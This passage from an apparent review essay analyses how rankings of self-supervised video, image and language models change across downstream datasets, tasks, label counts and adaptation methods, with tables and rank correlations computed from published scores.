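| MoCo | Contrastive, with a method designed for still images | 83.3 | 53.6 |

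Thoker and colleagues colour the cells of their tables to show ranks but don't report rank correlations, so every rho below is a new calculation from their published scores. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they share, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

The nine models rank almost the same on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, with a rho of 0.95. When Thoker and colleagues later fine-tuned the same models on Kinetics-400 itself, the ranking again nearly matched UCF-101's, with a rho of 0.97. UCF-101 is the reference here, but using either of the other two would make little difference.

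Thoker and colleagues searched for good fine-tuning settings on each downstream dataset, then used the same settings for all the models. No model got more tuning than another, but the shared settings may suit some pretrained models better than others. The ranking changed again when they ran linear probes on the recognition datasets.

The pre-training was less uniform, since the weights came from the methods' original developers. Training ranged from 90 passes through the data for CtP to 400 for AVID-CMA, and the number of clips per training step varied from 16 to 1,024. Three of the methods (GDT, AVID-CMA and SeLaVi) also used the videos' sound. Any of these choices, as well as the pre-training goal, could explain a difference between two models.

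Two more models served as reference points. One started from random weights, with no pre-training, and the other was pre-trained on Kinetics-400 using its labels.

### How far a dataset is from Kinetics

Before comparing the models, Thoker and colleagues described how each downstream dataset differs from Kinetics-400 on five attributes, including label overlap and the average length of an action in seconds. They judged two others by eye: the point of view (first or third person) and the variety of settings. The settings range from the many places in Kinetics-400 to the single laboratory of NTU-60, a dataset of everyday actions.

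The fifth is temporal awareness, the number of frames a model needs to see before more frames stop helping. To measure it, they took the supervised model, fine-tuned it with clips of different lengths and recorded its score f_t with t frames. Temporal awareness is then the smallest t for which

100 × (f_{t+1} − f_t) / f_t < 1

It is the point at which one more frame improves the score by less than 1% of its value. That point is 7 frames for UCF-101 and 32 for EPIC-Kitchens-100, a dataset of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. Many UCF-101 actions are recognisable almost from a single frame, whereas telling "open" from "close" in a kitchen requires seeing what changes.

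The five attributes don't combine into a single measure of distance from Kinetics-400. UCF-101 is clearly close to it and EPIC-Kitchens is clearly far, but whether gymnastics in a stadium is farther than everyday actions in a laboratory depends on which attribute matters most.

### Domain

The domain experiments keep the same task, naming the action in a clip, and use each dataset's full training set. Gym-99, the main part of FineGym, covers 99 gymnastic moves. In the main comparison on EPIC-Kitchens, the models predict only the verb, from 97 options. All scores are percentages, and the rows stay in UCF-101 order.

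| Method | UCF-101 | NTU-60 | Gym-99 | Something-Something-v2 | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT | 91.3 | 93.9 | 90.5 | 58.0 | 37.3 |
| TCLR | 90.8 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 59.8 | 36.2 |
| CtP | 90.1 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 |
| AVID-CMA | 88.8 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 29.9 |
| RSPNet | 88.7 | 93.9 | 91.1 | 59.0 | 42.7 |
| Pretext-Contrast | 87.7 | 93.9 | 90.5 | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| SeLaVi | 85.2 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
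| VideoMoCo | 84.9 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 43.6 |
| MoCo | 83.3 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 57.1 | 26.4 |
| No pre-training | 77.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 57.1 | 25.7 |
| Supervised | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 60.8 | 47.7 |

EPIC-Kitchens has no ties among the nine, so it makes a convenient worked example. From the top row down, the nine models rank 4, 5, 2, 8, 3, 6, 7, 1 and 9 there. On UCF-101 they rank 1 to 9. The differences, ignoring sign, are 3, 3, 1, 4, 2, 0, 0, 7 and 0, and their squares sum to 88. With n = 9, n(n² − 1) is 720, so

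ρ = 1 − 6 × 88 / 720 = 0.27

The two rankings put 14 of the 36 possible pairs of models (39%) in opposite order. Using UCF-101 to choose between two of these models for kitchen videos would have worked only somewhat better than tossing a coin.

VideoMoCo ranks eighth on UCF-101 and first on EPIC-Kitchens, which accounts for more than half of the 88 in summed squared rank differences. It beats MoCo by 17 points on EPIC-Kitchens but by only 1.6 on UCF-101.

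On Something-Something-v2, rho is 0.36. AVID-CMA, fourth on UCF-101, drops to last with 52.0%, which is 5.1 points below the network started from random weights without pre-training. A user who had looked only at UCF-101 would not have expected this, because AVID-CMA beats random weights there by 11.5 points.

Rho is 0.44 on both NTU-60 and Gym-99, but on NTU-60 the value means little, because the models' order there is mostly due to small chance differences. The nine models score within 1.5 points of each other, and the network with no pre-training scores 92.9%, more than SeLaVi. NTU-60 has 40,320 training clips, enough for the network to learn the actions with little help from pre-training.

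The order can change even between two questions about the same clips. Thoker and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to name the object in each EPIC-Kitchens clip, such as the pan or the onion. CtP, second on verbs with 42.8%, is sixth on nouns with 12.0%, while MoCo rises from last to fourth. Rho between the verb and noun rankings is 0.45, and between the UCF-101 and noun rankings it is −0.12. Noun scores are low for every model, with RSPNet the highest at 18.7%, and Thoker and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the network.

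### Samples and actions

The next table covers the smallest training sets that Thoker and colleagues used, which have 1,000 clips, and two subsets of FineGym that each contain similar actions. UB-S1 contains circles around the uneven bars, and FX-S1 contains 11 kinds of leap, jump and hop from floor exercises. The figures are means and standard deviations over three fine-tuning runs.

| Method | UCF-101, 1,000 clips | Gym-99, 1,000 clips | UB-S1 | FX-S1 |
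|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT | 78.4 ± 0.2 | 45.6 ± 0.6 | 83.4 ± 1.6 | 66.0 ± 0.3 |
| TCLR | 72.6 ± 1.9 | 26.3 ± 1.0 | 84.7 ± 1.1 | 60.7 ± 0.7 |
| CtP | 61.0 ± 1.5 | 32.9 ± 1.9 | 88.8 ± 0.5 | 79.1 ± 0.5 |
| AVID-CMA | 68.2 ± 0.5 | 33.4 ± 0.8 | 87.3 ± 1.0 | 68.0 ± 0.9 |
| RSPNet | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 83.6 ± 1.3 | 65.4 ± 1.7 |
| Pretext-Contrast | 64.6 ± 2.3 | 27.5 ± 1.6 | 86.1 ± 0.8 | 66.1 ± 0.3 |
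| SeLaVi | 69.0 ± 1.9 | 30.2 ± 0.9 | 80.9 ± 1.6 | 51.3 ± 1.0 |
| VideoMoCo | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 20.6 ± 0.8 | 83.9 ± 1.6 | 57.3 ± 2.9 |
| MoCo | 60.4 ± 1.0 | 30.9 ± 1.0 | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 65.0 ± 1.2 |
| No pre-training | 38.3 ± 1.4 | 22.7 ± 3.5 | 82.3 ± 2.1 | 46.6 ± 1.8 |
| Supervised | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 51.3 ± 0.1 | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 79.0 ± 2.0 |

CtP is third with the full UCF-101 training set, scoring 90.1%, 1.2 points behind GDT, but falls to eighth with 1,000 clips, scoring 61.0%, 17.4 points behind. The clips and classes are the same, so the number of labels must be the cause of the drop in rank. Rho between the two rankings is 0.58.

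The disagreement may fade quickly as labels are added. In their supplement, Thoker and colleagues report Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores, rather than the ranks, follow a straight line. The correlation between scores with 1,000 labelled UCF-101 clips and scores with the full set is 0.78, and it rises to 0.92 with 2,000 clips.

Gymnastics doesn't follow that pattern. Rho between the Gym-99 rankings with all 20,484 clips and with 1,000 is only 0.17, though only the number of labels differs. With 1,000 clips, TCLR falls from second to eighth, and GDT rises from a tie for fifth to first, 12 points ahead of the next model. Doing well with few labels also doesn't seem to be a single ability, since rho between the two 1,000-clip rankings is only 0.23. GDT leads both, but TCLR, eighth on Gym-99, is third on the other.

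On FX-S1, CtP leads by 11 points and TCLR drops to seventh. The ranking's rho with UCF-101 is 0.47. FX-S1 has only about 1,900 training clips, so it differs from Gym-99 in the number of labels as well as in how fine-grained the actions are. Scarce labels can't fully explain the change in ranking, because CtP is one of the weakest models when trained on 1,000 clips of UCF-101.

UB-S1 has the lowest rho of the four columns, 0.18, but its order is the least certain. Five models (TCLR, MoCo, VideoMoCo, RSPNet and GDT) lie within 1.3 points of one another, and four of them have standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.6. If GDT, the last of the five, had come first among them and the others had kept their order, rho would have been 0.52. CtP's lead over all five is much larger than the noise.

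Thoker and colleagues also tested two broader subsets of FineGym. On Floor, with 35 moves, rho with UCF-101 is 0.66 and CtP leads again. On Vault, with six moves and about 1,000 training clips, rho is 0.30 and CtP is second to last with 26.8%, ten points behind GDT. So CtP is not consistently the best model for fine distinctions, even within gymnastics.

One change left the order of the models mostly intact. Gym-288 adds 189 rare moves to Gym-99, some with only one or two training examples. Average accuracy per class falls from about 86% to about 54%, but the rank correlation (rho) between the two datasets is 0.89. This matches the pattern in the image experiments, and of the four changes, it is the one where the new data are most like the old.

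### Tasks

Three of the other tasks use clips from UCF-101, which keeps the domain fixed. In action detection, the model must draw a box around the person acting, track them through the clip and name the action. Repetition counting is the push-up task. In arrow-of-time prediction, the model must decide whether a clip plays forwards or backwards, so random guessing scores 50%.

The last two tasks change the domain as well. Charades contains longer videos that people filmed of their daily activities at home, and the model must list all the actions in each. AVA contains film clips, in which the model must detect people and name what they are doing. Detection and Charades scores are mean average precision, which rewards finding the right actions without false alarms.

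| Method | Detection, UCF-101 | Counting error | Arrow of time | Charades | Detection, AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT | 46.3 | 0.123 | 76.4 | 8.5 | 12.6 |
| TCLR | 47.6 | 0.142 | 85.6 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| CtP | 46.5 | 0.178 | 77.1 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| AVID-CMA | 43.5 | 0.148 | 83.3 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| RSPNet | 46.7 | 0.145 | 87.0 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Pretext-Contrast | 46.2 | 0.164 | 77.2 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
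| SeLaVi | 41.9 | 0.162 | 77.4 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| VideoMoCo | 44.0 | 0.185 | 72.9 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| MoCo | 41.6 | 0.208 | 80.3 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| No pre-training | 32.7 | 0.217 | 56.1 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Supervised | 48.2 | 0.132 | 77.0 | 23.5 | 17.9 |

Models' ranks in action recognition on UCF-101 predict their ranks on two of the first three tasks fairly well, with a rho of 0.72 for detection and 0.80 for counting (ranking lower errors higher). CtP is the main exception in counting, where it comes seventh. The second- to fourth-placed models in counting are within 0.006 of each other, less than the standard deviation of about 0.01, so their exact order is uncertain.

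Changing the task reordered the models even though the domain stayed the same. For the arrow of time, the task of telling whether a video runs forwards or backwards, rho is 0.07. GDT is the best of the nine at recognising actions in these videos but eighth at this task, and MoCo rises from last to fourth. GDT's pre-training had taught it to treat a clip and its reversal as the same.

On Charades, rho is 0.25. Six of the nine models score between 8.2 and 9.0, hardly more than the 7.9 of a network with no pre-training, so the middle of that ranking carries little information. AVA is the only one of these tasks with a negative rho, −0.28. RSPNet ranks first on that task, VideoMoCo is second, and CtP and AVID-CMA tie for last.

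### The supervised model

Thoker and colleagues compared the nine self-supervised models with the supervised model throughout, and the supervised model usually did better. It ranks first on Something-Something-v2, EPIC-Kitchens, both 1,000-clip tests, Charades and AVA. On Charades it scores almost twice as high as TCLR, the best of the nine. But seven of the nine do better on the arrow-of-time test, GDT counts more accurately, and CtP and AVID-CMA score higher on UB-S1, AVID-CMA by only 0.2 points.

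UCF-101 ranks the supervised model first as well, so it did identify a model that was a good choice for most of these problems. (Its lead on UCF-101 is less certain than the table suggests. The 2022 paper gives its accuracy as 93.9%, but in *SEVERE++* Thoker and colleagues give 91.4%, which would put it only 0.1 points ahead of GDT.)

Including the supervised model changes the correlations considerably. The r values in the supplement count it as a tenth point. For AVA, Thoker and colleagues report r = 0.45, a moderate positive correlation, but without the supervised model the scores in their tables give an r of about −0.10. One model that scores far higher than the rest on both axes can produce a positive correlation even when the other nine show none. For someone choosing a self-supervised method, the correlation across those nine is the relevant one.

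### What nine models can show

The next table gives rho for thirteen downstream settings, the best of the nine models in each, and how far GDT, the UCF-101 winner, was behind that model.

| Setting | Rho with UCF-101 | Best of the nine | GDT behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60 | 0.44 | CtP | 0.4 points |
| Gym-99 | 0.44 | CtP | 1.5 points |
| Something-Something-v2 | 0.36 | TCLR | 1.8 points |
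| EPIC-Kitchens, verbs | 0.27 | VideoMoCo | 6.3 points |
| UCF-101, 1,000 clips | 0.58 | GDT | – |
| Gym-99, 1,000 clips | 0.50 | GDT | – |
| FX-S1 | 0.47 | CtP | 13.1 points |
| UB-S1 | 0.18 | CtP | 5.4 points |
| Detection, UCF-101 | 0.72 | TCLR | 1.3 points |
| Repetition counting | 0.80 | GDT | – |
| Arrow of time | 0.07 | RSPNet | 10.6 points |
| Charades | 0.25 | TCLR | 3.7 points |
| Detection, AVA | −0.28 | RSPNet | 1.5 points |

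With nine models, rho has to reach about 0.70 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation that strong about one time in twenty. Only the correlations for detection and counting reach this threshold, and both tasks use clips from UCF-101.

Nine models are too few to detect a moderate relation reliably, so these results do not show that UCF-101 is unrelated to the other eleven. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would reach 0.70 only about one time in five. For the 0.36 on Something-Something-v2, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8, which is consistent with either a mild reversal or a quite useful benchmark.

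The interval does rule out a correlation as high as the one Kornblith and colleagues found for their 16 image networks, where the rho between ImageNet accuracy and average fine-tuned accuracy was 0.97. If the true correlation were that high, nine models would very rarely produce a rho of 0.36 by chance, and even more rarely 0.07 or −0.28. The video results are too weak to show that the benchmark is uninformative, but they do show that it is much less informative than ImageNet was in that experiment.

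Removing a single model can also change the correlation a lot. Without VideoMoCo, rho for EPIC-Kitchens would be 0.62 instead of 0.27. Thoker and colleagues chose models whose weights were public and fitted the common network, so the nine aren't a random sample of video methods, and a different nine could have given noticeably different values.

Noise from fine-tuning matters less than the small number of models. On UCF-101, Thoker and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points, while GDT and MoCo differ by 8 points. The largest changes in rank are also far too big for this noise to explain. AVID-CMA scores 52.0% on Something-Something-v2, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the next-lowest model scores more than four points higher. These deviations come from repeatedly fine-tuning one set of pre-trained weights per method, so they don't include variation between pre-training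 runs.

Part of the contrast with the image results comes from averaging, because the image figure is for an average over 12 datasets, while each rho in the table is for a single setting. Ordering the video models by their average rank over all thirteen settings gives a rho of 0.73 with UCF-101. Leaving out the four settings that use UCF-101 clips lowers it to 0.53, which is still higher than the rho for any of the other nine settings alone. UCF-101 was a better guide to which models did well in general than to which would do well on a particular problem, which is what most users need to know.

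The nine video models use publicly released weights with varied pre-training, so the rho of 0.48 that Kornblith and colleagues found for such weights may be the fairer comparison. However, their figure comes from linear classifiers, while the video figures come from fine-tuning.

### Limits and the SEVERE benchmark

Thoker and colleagues name several limits of their study. Because of computing costs, they used only Kinetics-400 as pre-training data and relied on public weights whose training they couldn't control. Using one network made the comparison fair, but that network is too weak for a dataset like EPIC-Kitchens. All their tasks concern human actions, so the results don't cover animal behaviour or tracking several objects at once. They also note that many factors beyond the four they tested could matter.

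Since few laboratories would repeat 500 experiments for each new model, they proposed a shorter set of tests, the SEVERE benchmark (for "sensitivity of video representations"). It has two tests for each factor:

- Domain: Something-Something-v2 and Gym-99
- Samples: 1,000 clips of UCF-101 and 1,000 of Gym-99
- Actions: FX-S1 and UB-S1
- Task: repetition counting on UCF-101 and listing the actions in Charades videos

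The correlations don't suggest that the eight chosen settings exaggerate how poorly rankings carry over, even though the researchers chose several of them because the models changed rank or did badly there. Rho with UCF-101 averages 0.45 over those eight settings and 0.24 over the five left out, which include AVA and the arrow of time.

Deng (2023), in *A Large scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning*, introduced BEAR, another broad set of tests, and used it on six video models with supervised and self-supervised pre-training. Deng concluded that the best current models couldn't guarantee high performance on data close to real applications. This conclusion concerns the models' scores, so it is compatible with either view of whether rankings carry over.

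In *TrackMAE*, Vandeghen, Thoker and colleagues (2026) ran SEVERE's eight tests on their own model and several other recent transformers. The best score among these models on Something-Something-v2 is 72.8%, 13 points above the best of the nine older models. On the leaps and jumps of FX-S1, the best score is 59.0%, 20 points below CtP's 2022 score.

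## The case that rankings disagree because models are adapted differently

The experiments described so far gave models very different amounts of training on the new data. Recht and colleagues gave their classifiers none, Salaudeen and Hardt trained each architecture on a million images, and Thoker and colleagues fine-tuned their video models on anything from about a thousand clips to more than a hundred thousand. Supporters of the third view think these differences explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. They argue that a score reflects both how good a model is and how well its earlier training happened to prepare it for that test. On this view, rankings differ because preparation varies from one benchmark to the next, and they should agree once models are equally prepared.

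In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang compares the usual way of benchmarking models to giving students an exam without letting them prepare. Students who have taken courses that overlap with the questions score higher, even though they are no more able.

Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text and can then answer written questions without further training. Most visual encoders need at least a new classifier to handle new categories, so the argument may not apply to them.

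### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. The phrase excludes training on the test questions themselves, which is widely regarded as cheating. A developer might mix question-and-answer exercises into the pre-training text, or try several text mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons unfair if some developers do more of it than others.

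They tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so they divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to pre-train it, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point below which more computation doesn't raise accuracy. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

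Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero. Newer models gained little from the fine-tuning, while older models gained a lot, including some that had scored no better than guessing.

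The study tested this explanation by trying to produce the same gap on purpose. It fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the task data. These copies led the untreated models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both groups further again reduced the lead to about half a point.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that newer models had simply memorised test questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually count the option a model rates as the most probable continuation of the question as its answer. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists the options and asks for a choice, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions hadn't changed, so practice with the format is the better explanation.

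### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this correction into a way of running benchmarks. For each model and each benchmark, they

1. took up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training data;
2. fine-tuned the model on them for five passes, separately at three learning rates (the size of each change to the weights);
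3. kept the version that did best on separate validation data;
4. scored that version on the test questions.

They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then computed Kendall's tau between the rankings for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau averaged 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs.

The share of model pairs that two benchmarks order differently therefore fell from 24% to 12% on average. Agreement improved most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74, so the share of pairs ordered differently fell from 38% to 13%.

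Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the single factor that accounts for the most variation in scores across models. This factor explained 70% of the variation before the extra training and 86% after it. Among the 26 Qwen models, the share rose from 74% to 93%. If the factor explained all the variation, one number per model would be enough to predict the models' ranking on every benchmark. A model's value on this factor rises with the amount of computation used in pre-training.

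Fine-tuning might have created this common order rather than revealed it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning, using text written after the models' release. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with a tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51.

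The wide range of model sizes somewhat inflates the final figure of 0.76. The largest model has 200 times as many weights as the smallest, and pairs that far apart are easy to order. That can't explain the rise from 0.52, though, because the models were the same before and after. A more serious limit is that the result covers only benchmarks on which fine-tuning works. Zhang and colleagues dropped six on which it went wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve.

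Many benchmarks have no training data, so *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a variant that needs only one labelled example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a model's better outputs. The program first trains the model on the labelled example to teach it the format. The model then answers each benchmark question several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. The true answers are needed only for the final scoring.

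This variant brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two maths benchmarks, much closer together. It did not change the rankings on GSM8K and a similar benchmark, since they already agreed. Models that practised on half of the test questions did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that practising on the questions without the answers did not inflate scores much. The evidence on rankings covers only three benchmarks, all in maths, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 24.

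*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* also reports a weakness of the original method. One model's accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which of several maths collections supplied the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune it. With the new method, changing the single labelled example moved accuracy by less than one point. The order of models might not change, since all their scores could rise or fall together, but scores after "the same preparation" still depend on the data chosen for it.

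### Video models with equal fine-tuning

Thoker and colleagues fine-tuned all nine video models from 2022 in the same way, which is close to train-before-test. The models' rankings on UCF-101 and EPIC-Kitchens still differed on the order of 39% of pairs, compared with the average of 12% for language models.

Rankings may disagree because some video models were adapted less completely than others. Zhang and colleagues kept the best of three learning rates for each language model, whereas the video models all used the same settings on a given dataset.

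The choice of models probably matters more than how they are adapted. The common factor among language models rises with pre-training computation, which varies widely across the 61 models. The nine video models differ mainly in their pre-training goals. Fine-tuning can remove an unfair advantage, but if one model learned to follow motion and another to match pictures with sound, there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to put them in the same order on every benchmark.

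### Frozen and fine-tuned rankings on the same data

If adaptation matters as much as supporters of the third view think, changing only the adaptation should also reorder the models, even with the same data and task. Video results can test this, because Thoker and colleagues ran linear probes as well as fine-tuning in both of their studies. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the nine convolutional models, ordered by fine-tuned accuracy on UCF-101.

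| Method | UCF-101, frozen | UCF-101, fine-tuned | Kinetics-400, frozen | Kinetics-400, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT | 75.7 | 91.3 | 38.6 | 67.1 |
| TCLR | 63.3 | 90.8 | 19.9 | 68.1 |
| CtP | 37.9 | 90.1 | 7.6 | 67.1 |
| AVID-CMA | 78.1 | 88.8 | 43.5 | 66.6 |
| RSPNet | 76.6 | 88.7 | 46.0 | 66.4 |
| Pretext-Contrast | 57.2 | 87.7 | 22.4 | 66.1 |
| SeLaVi | 51.2 | 85.2 | 24.1 | 65.5 |
| VideoMoCo | 66.3 | 84.9 | 31.0 | 65.0 |
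| MoCo | 65.4 | 83.3 | 34.5 | 64.3 |

The rank correlation (rho) between the frozen and fine-tuned rankings, again calculated from the published scores, is 0.10 on UCF-101 and −0.23 on Kinetics-400. CtP and GDT both reach 67.1% on Kinetics-400 after fine-tuning, but with frozen features GDT reaches 38.6% and CtP reaches 7.6%.

Without CtP, rho on UCF-101 would be 0.36, but another model behaves similarly. In *SEVERE++*, Thoker and colleagues added a tenth convolutional model, Tubelet-Contrast, which gets 91.0% on UCF-101 after fine-tuning but 37.1% with frozen features. Both models learned from artificial motions added to videos. Thoker and colleagues suggest that this makes them easy to adapt but leaves their frozen features poor at telling real videos apart.

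*SEVERE++* also covers seven newer models trained on video alone. All are transformers, which split a clip into patches and compute each patch's features from the others, and all were trained to fill in hidden parts of videos.

| Method | UCF-101, frozen | UCF-101, fine-tuned | Kinetics-400, frozen | Kinetics-400, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 80.7 | 95.4 | 47.5 | 81.3 |
| MME | 56.0 | 95.8 | 19.1 | 80.7 |
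| MGM | 62.5 | 96.0 | 19.8 | 80.6 |
| VideoMAE | 58.6 | 94.2 | 20.7 | 80.0 |
| MGMAE | 64.4 | 95.2 | 24.9 | 79.9 |
| MVD | 49.1 | 94.0 | 18.7 | 79.7 |
| EVEREST | 51.8 | 93.3 | 14.1 | 79.0 |

The two protocols agree better here, with a rho of 0.64 on Kinetics-400 and 0.57 on UCF-101. With only seven models, neither value is significantly different from zero. SIGMA leads under both protocols on Kinetics-400, and excluding it would lower rho there to 0.43. For the five models in *SEVERE++* that learned from videos paired with text, rho is 0.9 on both datasets, but five models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

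These results support part of the third view, because fine-tuning removes most of the gaps between models. On Kinetics-400, the nine convolutional models differ by up to 38 points when frozen and by less than 4 after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned rankings of these nine models agree less across datasets than their frozen rankings do. They should agree more if unequal preparation were the main reason for the disagreement.

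| Dataset | Rho with UCF-101, both fine-tuned | Rho with UCF-101, both frozen |
|---|---|---|
| NTU-60 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Gym-99 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The same nine models produced all four rows, so the rows aren't independent confirmations. On NTU-60, the small gaps between models after fine-tuning may explain the difference. Small gaps can't explain it on EPIC-Kitchens, where scores span 17 points after fine-tuning and only 6 when frozen. The pattern doesn't appear among the seven video-only transformers, whose frozen and fine-tuned rankings agree about equally well, on average, with their Kinetics-400 ranking.

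Rankings of satellite-image encoders also change with the method of adaptation. In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on ten kinds of infrastructure, such as airports and power plants. Six of the encoders could be both probed and fine-tuned. DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary web images, ranked first with both methods. SatlasPretrain S2 rose from fifth with frozen features to second after fine-tuning, and CROMA fell from third to last. Rho between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores and gains, is 0.31.

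The models in that experiment were also clearly prepared unequally for the task. SatlasPretrain's pre-training included labels for eight of the ten kinds of infrastructure, while DINOv3's probably included no aerial pictures of labelled facilities. DINOv3 still won, so earlier training on the labels didn't decide the ranking. The inputs weren't quite equal, though, since CROMA received only 6 of the 12 colour bands it was designed to use.

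### Why reconstruction can give weak frozen features

Most of the seven video-only transformers are weak when frozen and strong after fine-tuning. The same is true of image models that learn by filling in hidden patches. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) calls linear-probe and fine-tuned results "largely uncorrelated". The paper's masked autoencoder had lower linear-probe accuracy than MoCo v3, a contrastive model, but overtook it as soon as some of the last layers of each were fine-tuned.

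In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained two image transformers of the same size on ImageNet. One was a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden patches. The other used DINOv3's method, which mainly trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another view of the image. A linear probe reached 60.3% accuracy on the masked autoencoder's features and 83.4% on DINOv3's. Copying the labels of the most similar training images gave 31.4% and 82.2%.

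Part of the reason is that a network trained to fill in pixels reduces its error most by getting the large variations in brightness and colour right. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) separates images into components that account for most of the variation between pixels and components that account for little. The second group was more useful for recognising objects, but a reconstructing network learned it only late in training, after the first. The masked autoencoder in *Growing to See* was trained for about 160 passes through ImageNet, a tenth as many as in the original recipe, so longer training would probably have narrowed the gap.

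The useful information may also be present but spread out. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) notes that masked models spread localised features across patches. A linear probe usually uses the average of all the patches, which can blur a small object into its background. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) tested this on birdsong recordings represented as images. A small network trained on averaged features scored about 15%, while a probe that used the separate patches scored 50%, close to the 55% of full fine-tuning. The encoder stayed frozen for both probes, so most of the information that seemed to be missing was already in its features.

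Finally, the information may be in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Suppose two features, x and y, can each be positive or negative, and the class depends on whether their signs match. No weighted sum of x and y separates the classes, but their product does, so adding a layer that computes xy solves the problem. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, fine-tuning only the last transformer block (a group of layers) raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%.

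SIGMA's results suggest that what a model reconstructs matters more than the masking. Like the other six models, SIGMA fills in hidden regions, but it predicts groups of features from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3, instead of pixels. Its frozen accuracy on Kinetics-400 is nearly twice that of the next model, although all seven have the same architecture.

In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared 26 self-supervised image models and attributed most of the difference between linear-probe and fine-tuned results to the architecture, rather than to whether a model learned by reconstruction. But they rescaled the features before probing, which may have reduced the effect of the training goal. Rescaling helped masked models in particular, because useful features that vary little then count as much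 as the others.

### What more labels change

Fine-tuning a model on 100 examples adapts it very differently from fine-tuning it on 100,000. The 2022 video study found that changing only the number of labelled examples could change the ranking, and several image studies help explain why.

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, measured what pre-training is worth in labels. If a pre-trained model reaches some accuracy with n labelled examples, and a network trained from scratch needs m examples to reach the same accuracy, the utility of the pre-training is

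U(n) = m/n − 1

If 100 labels do the work of 500, the utility is 4. If pre-training saves no labels, it is zero.

The researchers rendered hundreds of thousands of artificial images of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and cars, so that they could have as many labels as they wanted. They could also vary the texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. They pre-trained networks with four self-supervised methods and fine-tuned them on growing numbers of labels. The utility of pre-training was high with few labels and fell towards zero as labels increased. This happened before accuracy had stopped improving, so pre-training stopped helping while the models still had more to learn.

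Newell and Deng conclude that pre-training mainly prevents overfitting. A network trained on few examples can easily memorise them, and starting from pre-trained weights steers it towards features that also work on new images. With plenty of examples, memorising is less likely and the benefit disappears.

Linear-probe accuracy didn't identify the methods that saved the most labels after fine-tuning. The contrastive method AMDIM had the best linear-probe accuracy on seven of eight datasets, but two other methods consistently saved more labels. One of them, trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, had a linear-probe accuracy of 33% on the hardest dataset, compared with 75% for AMDIM.

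A simple formula shows how more labels can both shrink gaps and change the order. Suppose that a model's error with n labels is

error = c + k/√n

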